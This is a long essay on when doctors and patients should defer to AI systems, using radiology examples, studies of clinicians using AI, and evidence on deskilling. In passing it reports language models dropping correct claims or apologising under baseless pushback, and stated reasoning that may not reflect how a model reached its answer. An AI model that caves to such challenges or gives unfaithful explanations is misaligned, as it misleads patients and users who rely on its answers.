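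The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's idea to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than merely adding to them. The radiologist would still remember the shadow, but it would no longer count for or against her conclusion. On this view, she is justified in treating a source this way if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what it believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski's larger aim was to defend traditional authorities, including the Catholic Church, to people who value thinking for themselves. She argues that a person who governs herself well will sometimes choose to believe on authority.

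The main argument for pre-emption is Raz's track record argument. Suppose the doctor and the system both read 1,000 scans, each with an even chance of showing a tumour, and their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to be wrong on the scans the doctor misreads than on the rest.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

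The doctor gets 800 scans right on her own and 900 if she always adopts the system's answer. Raz asks what happens if she gives the authority's view some extra weight but sometimes sticks to her own. Suppose she keeps her own answer in half of the 260 disagreements and has no skill in choosing which half. She then gets 850 right, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the system.

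Zagzebski also compares people with rats. If a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to bet on green only 75 per cent of the time, so they are right about 62 per cent of the time.

### Experts as advisers

On the total evidence view, people should weigh an authority's judgement together with their own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, defends this view by comparing experts to witnesses at a trial. Jurors listen to experts from both sides and then assess all the evidence. If an expert's word replaced the jurors' own reasons, there would be little point in having jurors.

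Lackey's most effective reply to Raz is that a person can follow an authority every time without setting her own reasons aside, by treating the authority's word as strong enough to outweigh them. If the radiologist did this with the system, she would still get 900 scans right. The track record argument therefore gives her a reason to adopt the system's answers, but no reason to stop counting the shadow as evidence.

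Lackey also thinks people could do better than 900 by following the authority except when they are certain it is wrong, but this is less convincing. As with Meehl's broken leg, a doctor's certainty helps only if it occurs mostly in the 80 disagreements where she is right, not the 180 where she is wrong. That is plausible if she notices that the system has analysed another patient's scan, but much less so if she is simply very sure of her reading of a shadow.

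The strongest argument for weighing an authority's word against other evidence is that people need their own reasons to recognise a bad authority. Zagzebski argues that a patient whose doctor tells him to take 4,000 pills an hour for life can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because he trusts his belief about the pills more than his belief in the doctor's competence. Lackey answers that this is just weighing. She gives a less absurd example of a churchgoer whose pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything the churchgoer knows about men and women, he has no basis for seeing that the claim is outrageous. If he later loses faith in the pastor, he may have spent years ignoring the evidence he now needs.

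Jäger points out that if authorities must actually be better placed to know, and not just seem so, the pastor isn't an authority. That saves the definition of authority, but it doesn't help the churchgoer, who can't tell whether the pastor meets it.

A better objection to weighing, from defenders of pre-emption, is that it can count the same evidence twice. If an authority has already considered my reasons, adding them to its verdict may give them too much weight. Jäger recounts a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned to fly a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, though he could not know whether the instructor had considered his calculations.

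The radiologist can often find out whether the system already had her evidence. It has analysed the same image, so the shadow is not new evidence, whereas a patient's recent injury would be if the system had no access to his history. But her reading of the shadow can still be informative, because she may notice something the system missed. Lackey allows for both possibilities in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), arguing that people should neither always add their own reasons to an authority's nor always let the authority's reasons replace them.

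### What a disagreement is worth

The two views differ most in how confident the radiologist should be. She and the system agree on 740 of the 1,000 scans, and they are right on 720 of those, about 97 per cent. They disagree on 260, and the system is right on 180 of those, about 69 per cent. On both views, she should therefore give the system's answer on every scan. But if she sets her own reading aside, she has only the system's general record to go on. She will then be 90 per cent confident each time, which is too low when they agree and much too high when they disagree.

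This matters when she can order another test. Suppose a further scan always settles the question, and is worth its cost and radiation whenever the chance of error is above 15 per cent. If she is always 90 per cent confident in the system's answer, she never orders one, and 100 patients get a wrong answer. If she weighs both readings, she orders one for each of the 260 disputed scans and corrects the system's 80 mistakes among them, leaving 20 patients with a wrong answer. She never overrules the system on the strength of her own reading, but she uses that reading to decide which patients to scan again.

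Pre-emption works better if the system gives a separate probability for each scan. If it gives 60 per cent for a blurred image, a doctor who adopts that figure will order a further test without consulting her own opinion. But she will still miss cases where the system is confident and wrong, and where she would have noticed the error had she relied on her own judgment.

For a patient who cannot read scans at all, the two views lead to the same result. If his guesses are no better than a coin toss, the system is right 90 per cent of the time whether he agrees with it or not, so his opinion adds nothing. Jäger describes a moderate position on which pre-emption is appropriate when someone has no idea and the authority is known to be very reliable, as in this case. That seems right, and it suggests that the radiologist's opinion deserves weight because of her training.

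The assumption that a tumour is as likely as not is unrealistic for screening, where most people are healthy. If 100 of 10,000 patients have a tumour and the system is right 90 per cent of the time for both ill and healthy patients, it will flag 90 ill patients and 990 healthy ones. A doctor who assumed every flagged patient had a tumour would be wrong 11 times out of 12. Even when she and the system both flag a patient, the chance of a tumour is only about 27 per cent. Before deferring to the system, she needs to know how common the disease is among the people she examines.

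### Shared mistakes

Doctors and systems often make the same mistakes. A tumour hidden behind a rib is hard for both to detect, and a system that learned from radiologists' diagnoses may have learned their errors too. In the next table, the doctor's accuracy stays at 80 per cent and the system's at 90 per cent, but the number of the 1,000 scans that both get wrong varies.

| Scans both get wrong | Scans on which they agree | Right when they agree | System right when they disagree |
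|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 (independent errors) | 740 | 97% | 69% |
| 60 | 820 | 93% | 78% |
| 100 (doctor shares every system error) | 900 | 89% | 100% |

As the overlap grows, agreement becomes less reassuring. Perhaps more surprisingly, the doctor also has less reason to doubt the system when they disagree. In the bottom row she never catches a system error, so every further test she orders because of a disagreement is wasted. Two readers are most useful together when they fail on different scans, so a hospital choosing a system should ask which cancers it misses as well as how many.

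The doctor's opinion also loses value as the system improves, much as human advisers in chess lost their usefulness. If the system were right 98 per cent of the time and errors were again independent, it would be right in about 92 per cent of disagreements. The hospital would have to repeat 212 scans to find 16 mistakes, which may still be worth doing for cancer.

### Can a machine be an authority?

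So far the system has been an authority only in that it is right more often. Rico Hauswald argues that this can be enough. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) summarise his 2025 paper as arguing that AI can be an epistemic authority in a functional sense, because people relate to it much as they do to human authorities. It has knowledge they lack, they can't follow how it reaches its answers, and they defer to it. A patient is in a similar position with a specialist whose reasoning he can't follow.

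Some critics think this changes the meaning of authority to include machines. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI as a source of testimony, classes Hauswald with writers who revise existing concepts to suit AI. Philosophers usually define testimony as something a speaker intends to communicate, and current AI systems probably have no such intentions. Authority may need less revision than testimony, though. *Epistemic Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Zagzebski already allows an object or even a strategy to be an authority.

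Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that real expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. An expert radiologist knows what a tumour is and why it matters, and can apply that knowledge to a case unlike any she has seen. On their account, a person who makes an AI system part of how she works can form a hybrid agent with it, and this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. They conclude that we owe any duty to defer to the hybrid, not to the system alone.

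This is a good reason not to call the system an expert. But it doesn't settle whether to accept the system's answer about a particular scan, because a source can be reliable without understanding anything. The argument also assumes that the hybrid is better than the system alone, which is an empirical question.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou raise a related doubt about medical AI. They start from the idea that a doctor's authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice, and argue that medical AI uses a different method. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues against Hauswald that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility. This objection seems to conflate two things people want from a doctor: a correct diagnosis and someone to answer for it. A machine may be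 able to supply the diagnosis even if somebody else has to answer for it.

### Lange's exceptions

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some systems may be authorities but argues that the usual objections to pre-emption become stronger when the authority is an AI. Any authority can overlook something that a less expert person knows. With AI, Lange thinks, an impressive record may lead users to assume that the system has already taken everything into account. Pre-emption can also trap people in a misguided community, as it trapped Lackey's churchgoer. AI can make this harder to notice because it can select what people see, and it lacks the hesitation or obvious incoherence that might expose a bad human expert. Finally, when people set aside their own good reasons and defer to a human expert, the expert can often give them other reasons, but many AI systems give only a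 verdict.

The point about selection applies better to a chatbot or a news feed than to a hospital system, which doesn't choose what radiologists read. The point about hesitation is also too general, since many imaging systems report a score, and a borderline score can serve as a warning. Lange's other two worries apply directly to scans. A doctor can easily assume that a system with an excellent track record was given information about last year's operation when it received only the image.

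Lange proposes that users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, as when a system tested on adults reads a child's scan.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

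These exceptions are sensible, but none clearly covers the radiologist's disagreement about the shadow. She is less reliable than the system, and the shadow was in the image it analysed, so under the rule she simply defers. Lange's more general principle, that a system's output should be one reason among others, is more useful to her than the list of exceptions. It allows her confidence to fall to 69 per cent, which gives her a reason for another test.

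Lange also hopes that his approach will preserve doctors' skills by keeping them involved. That could work only if doctors have time to form their own opinions. Evidence from endoscopists suggests that doctors' skills can fade once they are used to AI help. Lange concedes that few current systems meet his conditions, though he thinks narrowly focused imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests can come close.

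### How a patient could tell

The radiologist can compare the system's answers with biopsies and later scans, but a patient who puts his X-ray into a chatbot at home has no such results to check its answers against. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension in his position. He needs evidence to identify an authority, but once he has, he is supposed to believe things because the authority believes them.

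Jäger reports several checks that laypeople can make without knowing the subject. They can ask whether other authorities disagree, whether the source contradicts itself, and whether its claims conflict with what is known in other fields. Sometimes they can also test a prediction directly, for example by looking on a clear night for a comet that an astronomer said would be visible. Few medical claims are so easy to check, and a patient wrongly told that he is healthy may not find out for years.

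Lackey suggests judging experts by how well they advise. Someone who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable may still be able to tell which one explains the matter more clearly, listens better and is more open to their concerns. This is reasonable advice about human experts, who usually need some grasp of a subject to explain it well, but poor advice about chatbots, which can explain a wrong answer as clearly and patiently as a right one. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the ways people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new difficulty.

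Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, warn that this text may not describe how the model reached its answer, and cite evidence that an explanation can win people's trust even when its content is random. They recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons. That goes too far, because some reasons can be checked. If a system marks a spot on a scan as suspicious, a radiologist can re-examine it, whether or not the mark reflects how the system works.

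Arguing with a chatbot isn't a good test of its advice either. Alnasser and colleagues asked 14 language models questions on health, law and other subjects, then challenged their answers with stock phrases that added no evidence, such as "That's baseless". The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of 32,340 replies, but expressed agreement or sympathy, or apologised, in 85 per cent. The share of claims they abandoned ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 40 per cent for a small DeepSeek model. A patient who sees a chatbot back down may therefore have learned more about the model than about his illness. When the models had given health advice, 57 per cent of their replies to a challenge referred the user to another authority, often a doctor. That is prudent, but the patient must still decide whether to see a doctor, which he may have been trying to avoid.

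People also differ in how readily they trust machines in general. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026) reports a user study in which trust in automation was a main factor in whether people attributed authority to AI. Such trust is not evidence that a particular system is accurate. For most patients, the best available evidence is indirect, such as an independent trial on people like them and continued checks of the results by the hospital. They then rely on the researchers and the hospital as well as the machine.

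### What happens when doctors use these systems

Even the premise that the system is more accurate needs checking. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review that found that very few of the studies claiming AI outperformed clinicians had a design that could support the claim. A system can do well on stored images but worse in a clinic with different scanners and patients.

When AI is more accurate than people, those who use it usually improve but still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, medical and otherwise. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together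 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the scores are old, but the pattern makes sense. People who know a subject better than the AI can often tell when to ignore it, whereas people who know it less well tend to overrule it when it is right.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The histories made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced accuracy when it was uncertain.

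Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent when both often rested on the same features of the image. They reasoned as if they were in the top row of the earlier table when they were lower down. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

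Doctors can also defer too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Radiologists who had correctly judged a system to be reliable would also have followed some of its mistakes, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But a fall to 20 per cent suggests that the least experienced radiologists had largely stopped using what they could see, and so could no longer give a useful warning when the suggestion was wrong.

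Similar results have appeared outside imaging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, but a better model would not by itself have made the doctors better at using it.

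Breast screening gives more encouraging results, partly because hospitals have changed who reads which scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and needed 44 per cent fewer readings.

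Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. So it matters that Gommers and colleagues (2026) also counted the cancers found between screening rounds, which are often ones screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the figures are good evidence that reducing the number of readings did not make screening worse.

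A larger German study, by Eisemann and colleagues (2025), covered 463,094 women but did not assign them at random, because radiologists chose whether to use the AI system. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it. One feature of the system resembles the further test in the worked example. If a radiologist had classed a mammogram as normal but the system rated it highly suspicious, she received an alert to look again. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

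Whether doctors do better with AI therefore depends on what they are compared with. In breast screening, doctors with AI have done better than doctors without it. Neither study had a group of women whose mammograms were read only by the system, so neither could show whether the doctors improved on it. In the experiments that did make that comparison, doctors and other users mostly failed to improve on an AI that was better than they were. They might do better if disagreements with the AI led to another test or another reader, instead of leaving one person to decide when to overrule it.

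### Who answers for the error

Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who is away when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then gives the patient this diagnosis as a plain fact. Lackey thinks that Matilda may know it is true but still shouldn't assert it in this way, because she can't answer the questions that a patient is entitled to ask his doctor. A doctor who passes on an AI system's diagnosis is in a similar position, but she has no colleague who made the diagnosis and can go over the scan with her, and any explanation the system gives may be unreliable.

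She can still tell the patient how the system has performed on people like him and what would settle the matter. If she has not ignored her own reading, she can also tell him whether it agreed with the system's.

Deferring to an AI system doesn't remove the doctor's responsibility. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand work to AI enhancements remain just as responsible for mistakes in the result, though the designers may sometimes share the responsibility. The same division seems fair in medicine. The doctor should answer for using a system on a kind of patient it was never tested on, and its makers should answer for faults they concealed. A hospital that gives her thirty seconds per scan and expects her to catch the system's errors should answer for many of the ones she misses.

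Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in imagined lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had detected the brain bleed, about 73 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 50 per cent when the system had missed it too. If real juries react this way, a radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow the system's warnings even when she has good grounds to think they are false, and healthy patients will have more tests.

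A doctor who follows a better system on all 260 disputed scans will give the wrong answer on 80 that she had read correctly. If no further test was available, blaming her for those errors would be unfair, since relying on her own readings would have led to 180 errors. But if she could have ordered a test and didn't mention the disagreement, the patient has a legitimate complaint, because she had a reason to doubt the answer and gave him no chance to act on it.

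## Doctors and students after the assistant is switched off

A radiologist who disagrees with her AI system can help a patient only if she is still good at reading scans. If working with the system weakens that skill, her doubts will be less reliable and she will struggle when the system is down. Researchers call this deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would build or maintain it. Most of the evidence comes from doctors who examine the bowel and from people doing school exercises.

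### Four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera along the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as she looks.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used an AI system performed without it. Four Polish centres had installed the system at the end of 2021 for a trial in which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before installation with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Allowing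 for chance, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' sex and whether they were over 60 made almost no difference. However, the number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed practically the same at about six per 100 examinations.

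Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to an AI assistant become less motivated and less attentive when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when a system marked growths for them.

### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can show that detection fell but not why, because anything else that changed at the same time might be responsible. Ruling that out would require a group of similar doctors who went without AI during the same months. The studies of Go professionals also lacked such a group, but they had 66 years of nearly flat results from before the engines arrived, whereas the Polish study had three months.

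Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time.

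The patients may also have been different. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8 per cent of younger ones, so even a modest change in the patients' ages could change the overall rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. For 37 per cent of all patients, nobody had recorded why they were referred. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season might have affected the results. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the biggest falls, as one would expect if their rates that autumn had been unusually high by chance.

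With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than the 28.4 per cent the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI made up for. Or that winter's patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would also explain part of the fall on the days without AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

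Osmani also doubts that anyone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits. The harm to a patient whose adenoma is missed is the same either way, but the remedy differs. A doctor might correct a habit as soon as she notices it, while a lost skill takes retraining. Budzyń and two of his co-authors wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer. They were replying to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of several letters the journal printed under the study's own title.

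### Thirteen Norwegian doctors

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

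| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the system. After it was switched off, they found only slightly more than at the start, once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. The unadjusted rise is larger because the doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few examinations in the last phase. So there is no clear sign that these doctors lost skill or learned much from the system. Among the experienced doctors, three did better at the end than at the beginning and three did worse.

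Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper offers a possible explanation for their different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who still use AI on other days may search less carefully on days without it. If so, the effect is real but wears off once doctors stop using AI, which fits Osmani's suggestion about habits.

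The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. It had no comparison group either, and the inexperienced doctors had nearly two years to improve for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The results for the experienced group are compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the system than without it, perhaps because some of them disliked it and paid it little attention, which would also have made them unlikely to become dependent on it.

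### Fractions with the answers in a sidebar

Randomised experiments avoid the main problem with the Polish study because they assign the AI at random. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, which progressed from single subtractions to three-step calculations. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning and used the last three problems as the test.

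The people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20 per cent of the problems, compared with 11 per cent for the other group. Nobody lost money by answering wrongly, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

The first experiment had a flaw that made the gap look larger. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all. But participants with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The check removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group.

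The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The people without AI also got a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and vanished when the AI did. The gap in scores shrank to 71 per cent for the AI group against 77 per cent for the others. That gap is still unlikely to be chance, but the difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7, could easily be. The evidence that AI makes people give up on fractions is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it makes them do worse.

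A third experiment used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. After getting help with five questions, people answered 76 per cent of the next three correctly on their own, compared with 89 per cent for those who had no help. They skipped 8 per cent of these questions, while the others skipped 1 per cent. In this experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time.

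Many of the AI users were copying answers while the other group solved problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake. Nobody forgot how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour, but the practice the AI users missed must explain some of the gap. An additional group that spent the time on something unrelated would show how much. If that group did as badly on the test as the AI users, the assistant did no harm beyond taking up time its users could have spent practising.

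Pay may also have affected how hard people tried. They earned the same whether or not they worked on the last three problems, while a student in an exam or a doctor with a patient has good reason to keep going. The test also came immediately after the assistant was switched off, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

### Who asks for the answer

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The loss was concentrated among people who had mainly asked it for answers.

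| Main use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| *No assistant offered* | – | 77% | 7% |

The participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that hints are safe and answers are harmful. People who asked for hints may have been keener or better at fractions to begin with. The groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which is some evidence that they were similar. But people who were offered the assistant and never used it did much better than those who were never offered it, and an unused chatbot can hardly have taught them anything. They were probably stronger or more determined from the outset, in ways that three easy problems didn't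 reveal. If so, the people who asked for answers were probably weaker from the outset too.

### School mathematics and programming

A field experiment in schools gives better evidence about answers and hints, because the researchers decided which kind of help each student got. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied high-school students practising mathematics. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), those with unrestricted ChatGPT did better than other students during practice but worse in a later exam without it. Other students used a version that acted as a tutor and held back full solutions. Maier and colleagues say this version prevented the loss in exam performance, while Liu and colleagues say only that it reduced the loss.

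Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers who used AI while learning. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on programmers in which those who handed whole tasks to AI understood the concepts less well, though some ways of working with the AI preserved learning. Liu and colleagues describe Shen and Tamkin's sample as small. A meta-analysis of coding studies, which Maier and colleagues cite, found that AI made people more productive while they had it but had no significant effect on what they learned.

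Two widely discussed studies provide much weaker evidence, and neither shows a lasting decline. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which 54 adults wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. The chatbot users were worse at quoting their own essays straight afterwards, and recordings of their brain activity showed weaker connections between regions. Only 18 people came back for the final session, in which they switched methods. People can also be expected to remember sentences less well when they didn't write them. In the other study, Gerlich found that people who use AI more score lower on critical thinking, but he surveyed them only once, so people who find such thinking hard may turn to AI more often.

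The published record may also exaggerate the harm. Kewenig and colleagues warn of publication bias, journals' tendency to publish striking results more readily than dull ones. They also cite a large American university where ChatGPT's arrival had no significant effect on grades in the courses most exposed to it.

### Feeling helped

People are poor judges of what AI help does to them. The students in Bastani and colleagues' study didn't notice that practising with unrestricted ChatGPT had left them worse off. A likely reason, according to Maier and colleagues, is that a fluent explanation feels like understanding even to someone who has never applied the method. Thamus makes a similar complaint in the *Phaedrus* about readers who only seem wise, though these students had misled themselves.

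People can also lose track of how much of the work the AI did. Kewenig and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which the AI made 11 to 26 per cent of the contributions that shaped the work's goal, more than its users realised. They also report that people in several studies adopted AI output with little scrutiny while growing more confident in themselves.

People can also underrate AI help that improves their work. In Kewenig and colleagues' own experiment, 297 office workers and other professionals wrote two short briefs with an AI. For the first brief, half of them had an interface that made them state their goal and break the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. This group wrote better briefs and, three days later, remembered more about the topics, yet they rated the AI as less helpful than the others did and found the work more demanding. They still wrote better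 on the second brief, when the interface no longer guided them, but they still had the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have written better alone.

If people prefer the assistant that makes the work feel easy, a company that follows its satisfaction ratings may end up with a product that teaches them less. A student also cannot rely on her own impression of how much she has learned. To find out, she would have to close the chatbot and try a problem, much as Grove and Meehl advised clinicians to write down their predictions before seeing the outcome.

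### Assistants that hold back

One remedy is to build assistants that withhold the answer, like the tutor in Bastani and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer learning modes that guide students with questions. Maier and colleagues point out that weaker students may become discouraged when they can't get an answer, and that any student can open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

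They therefore left the answers available and tried to change what people knew about their own behaviour. In an experiment with 704 people, again on fractions, the assistant gave general guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the solution. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills. Others could earn points: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 after seeing an intermediate result and 1 after asking for the full solution. Everyone then took a test without AI.

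The message roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. Someone who would otherwise solve 60 per cent of the problems would solve about 69 per cent. The points had no detectable effect on either. This is encouraging, because such a message is easy to add and takes nothing away from anyone. Because the message was randomly assigned, the result also supports the idea that asking for answers causes some of the harm. But the participants were practising fractions in an online study and had little else to do, and a student with an essay due that night may ignore the same message.

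Learning doesn't always require more effort. In one experiment that Kewenig and colleagues describe, people practised writing job application letters with a tool that showed them high-quality examples written by AI. They worked less hard during practice than other participants but later wrote better letters unaided, even than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. Someone shown a good letter still has to adapt it to a different job, whereas someone given the answer to a sum has nothing left to do. Professional Go players have learned from engines in much the same way.

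Outside education, the companies that build assistants have given the problem little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss some relevant work, and researchers on education and medicine publish elsewhere. Still, Chalkidis and Søgaard are probably right that a company has no obvious commercial reason to encourage people to use its product less.

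### If the assistant is always there

All these experiments test people without the assistant. A sceptic may ask why that matters if people will nearly always have it. The answer depends on whether someone has lost a skill, never acquired it, or can no longer check the assistant's work.

Losing a skill matters least when the assistant is reliable. Suppose AI caused the whole of the Polish fall, and the system adds 8.1 percentage points to the detection rate doctors then achieve alone, the average gain in 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Doctors would find adenomas in 30.5 per cent of examinations with the system on and 22.4 per cent with it off, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had it. Patients as a group would be worse off only if the system was off for more than about a quarter of examinations, a failure rate no hospital would tolerate.

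This calculation depends on comparing assisted doctors with the same doctors before they had AI. Most trials instead compare them with doctors working unaided during the trial, some of whom may already have grown careless when working without AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this would make the AI look better than it is. In their data, doctors using the system found adenomas less often than they had before its introduction. If chance or a change in patients doesn't explain this, the loss of skill was harming patients every day, even when the system was working.

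Breakdowns also tend to affect everyone at once. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the example of a cyber-attack. A colleague can cover for one doctor who is ill, but when the system fails, every doctor in the hospital has to work without it, and all of them are out of practice.

**Never acquiring a skill** is harder to put right. The Norwegian results suggest that experienced doctors who give up AI can go back to working as they did before. Someone who never learned the skill can't do that, and may not know what she is missing. Children also need some skills to learn others. Liu and colleagues observe that a pupil who can't handle fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a calculator could do all the fractions for her.

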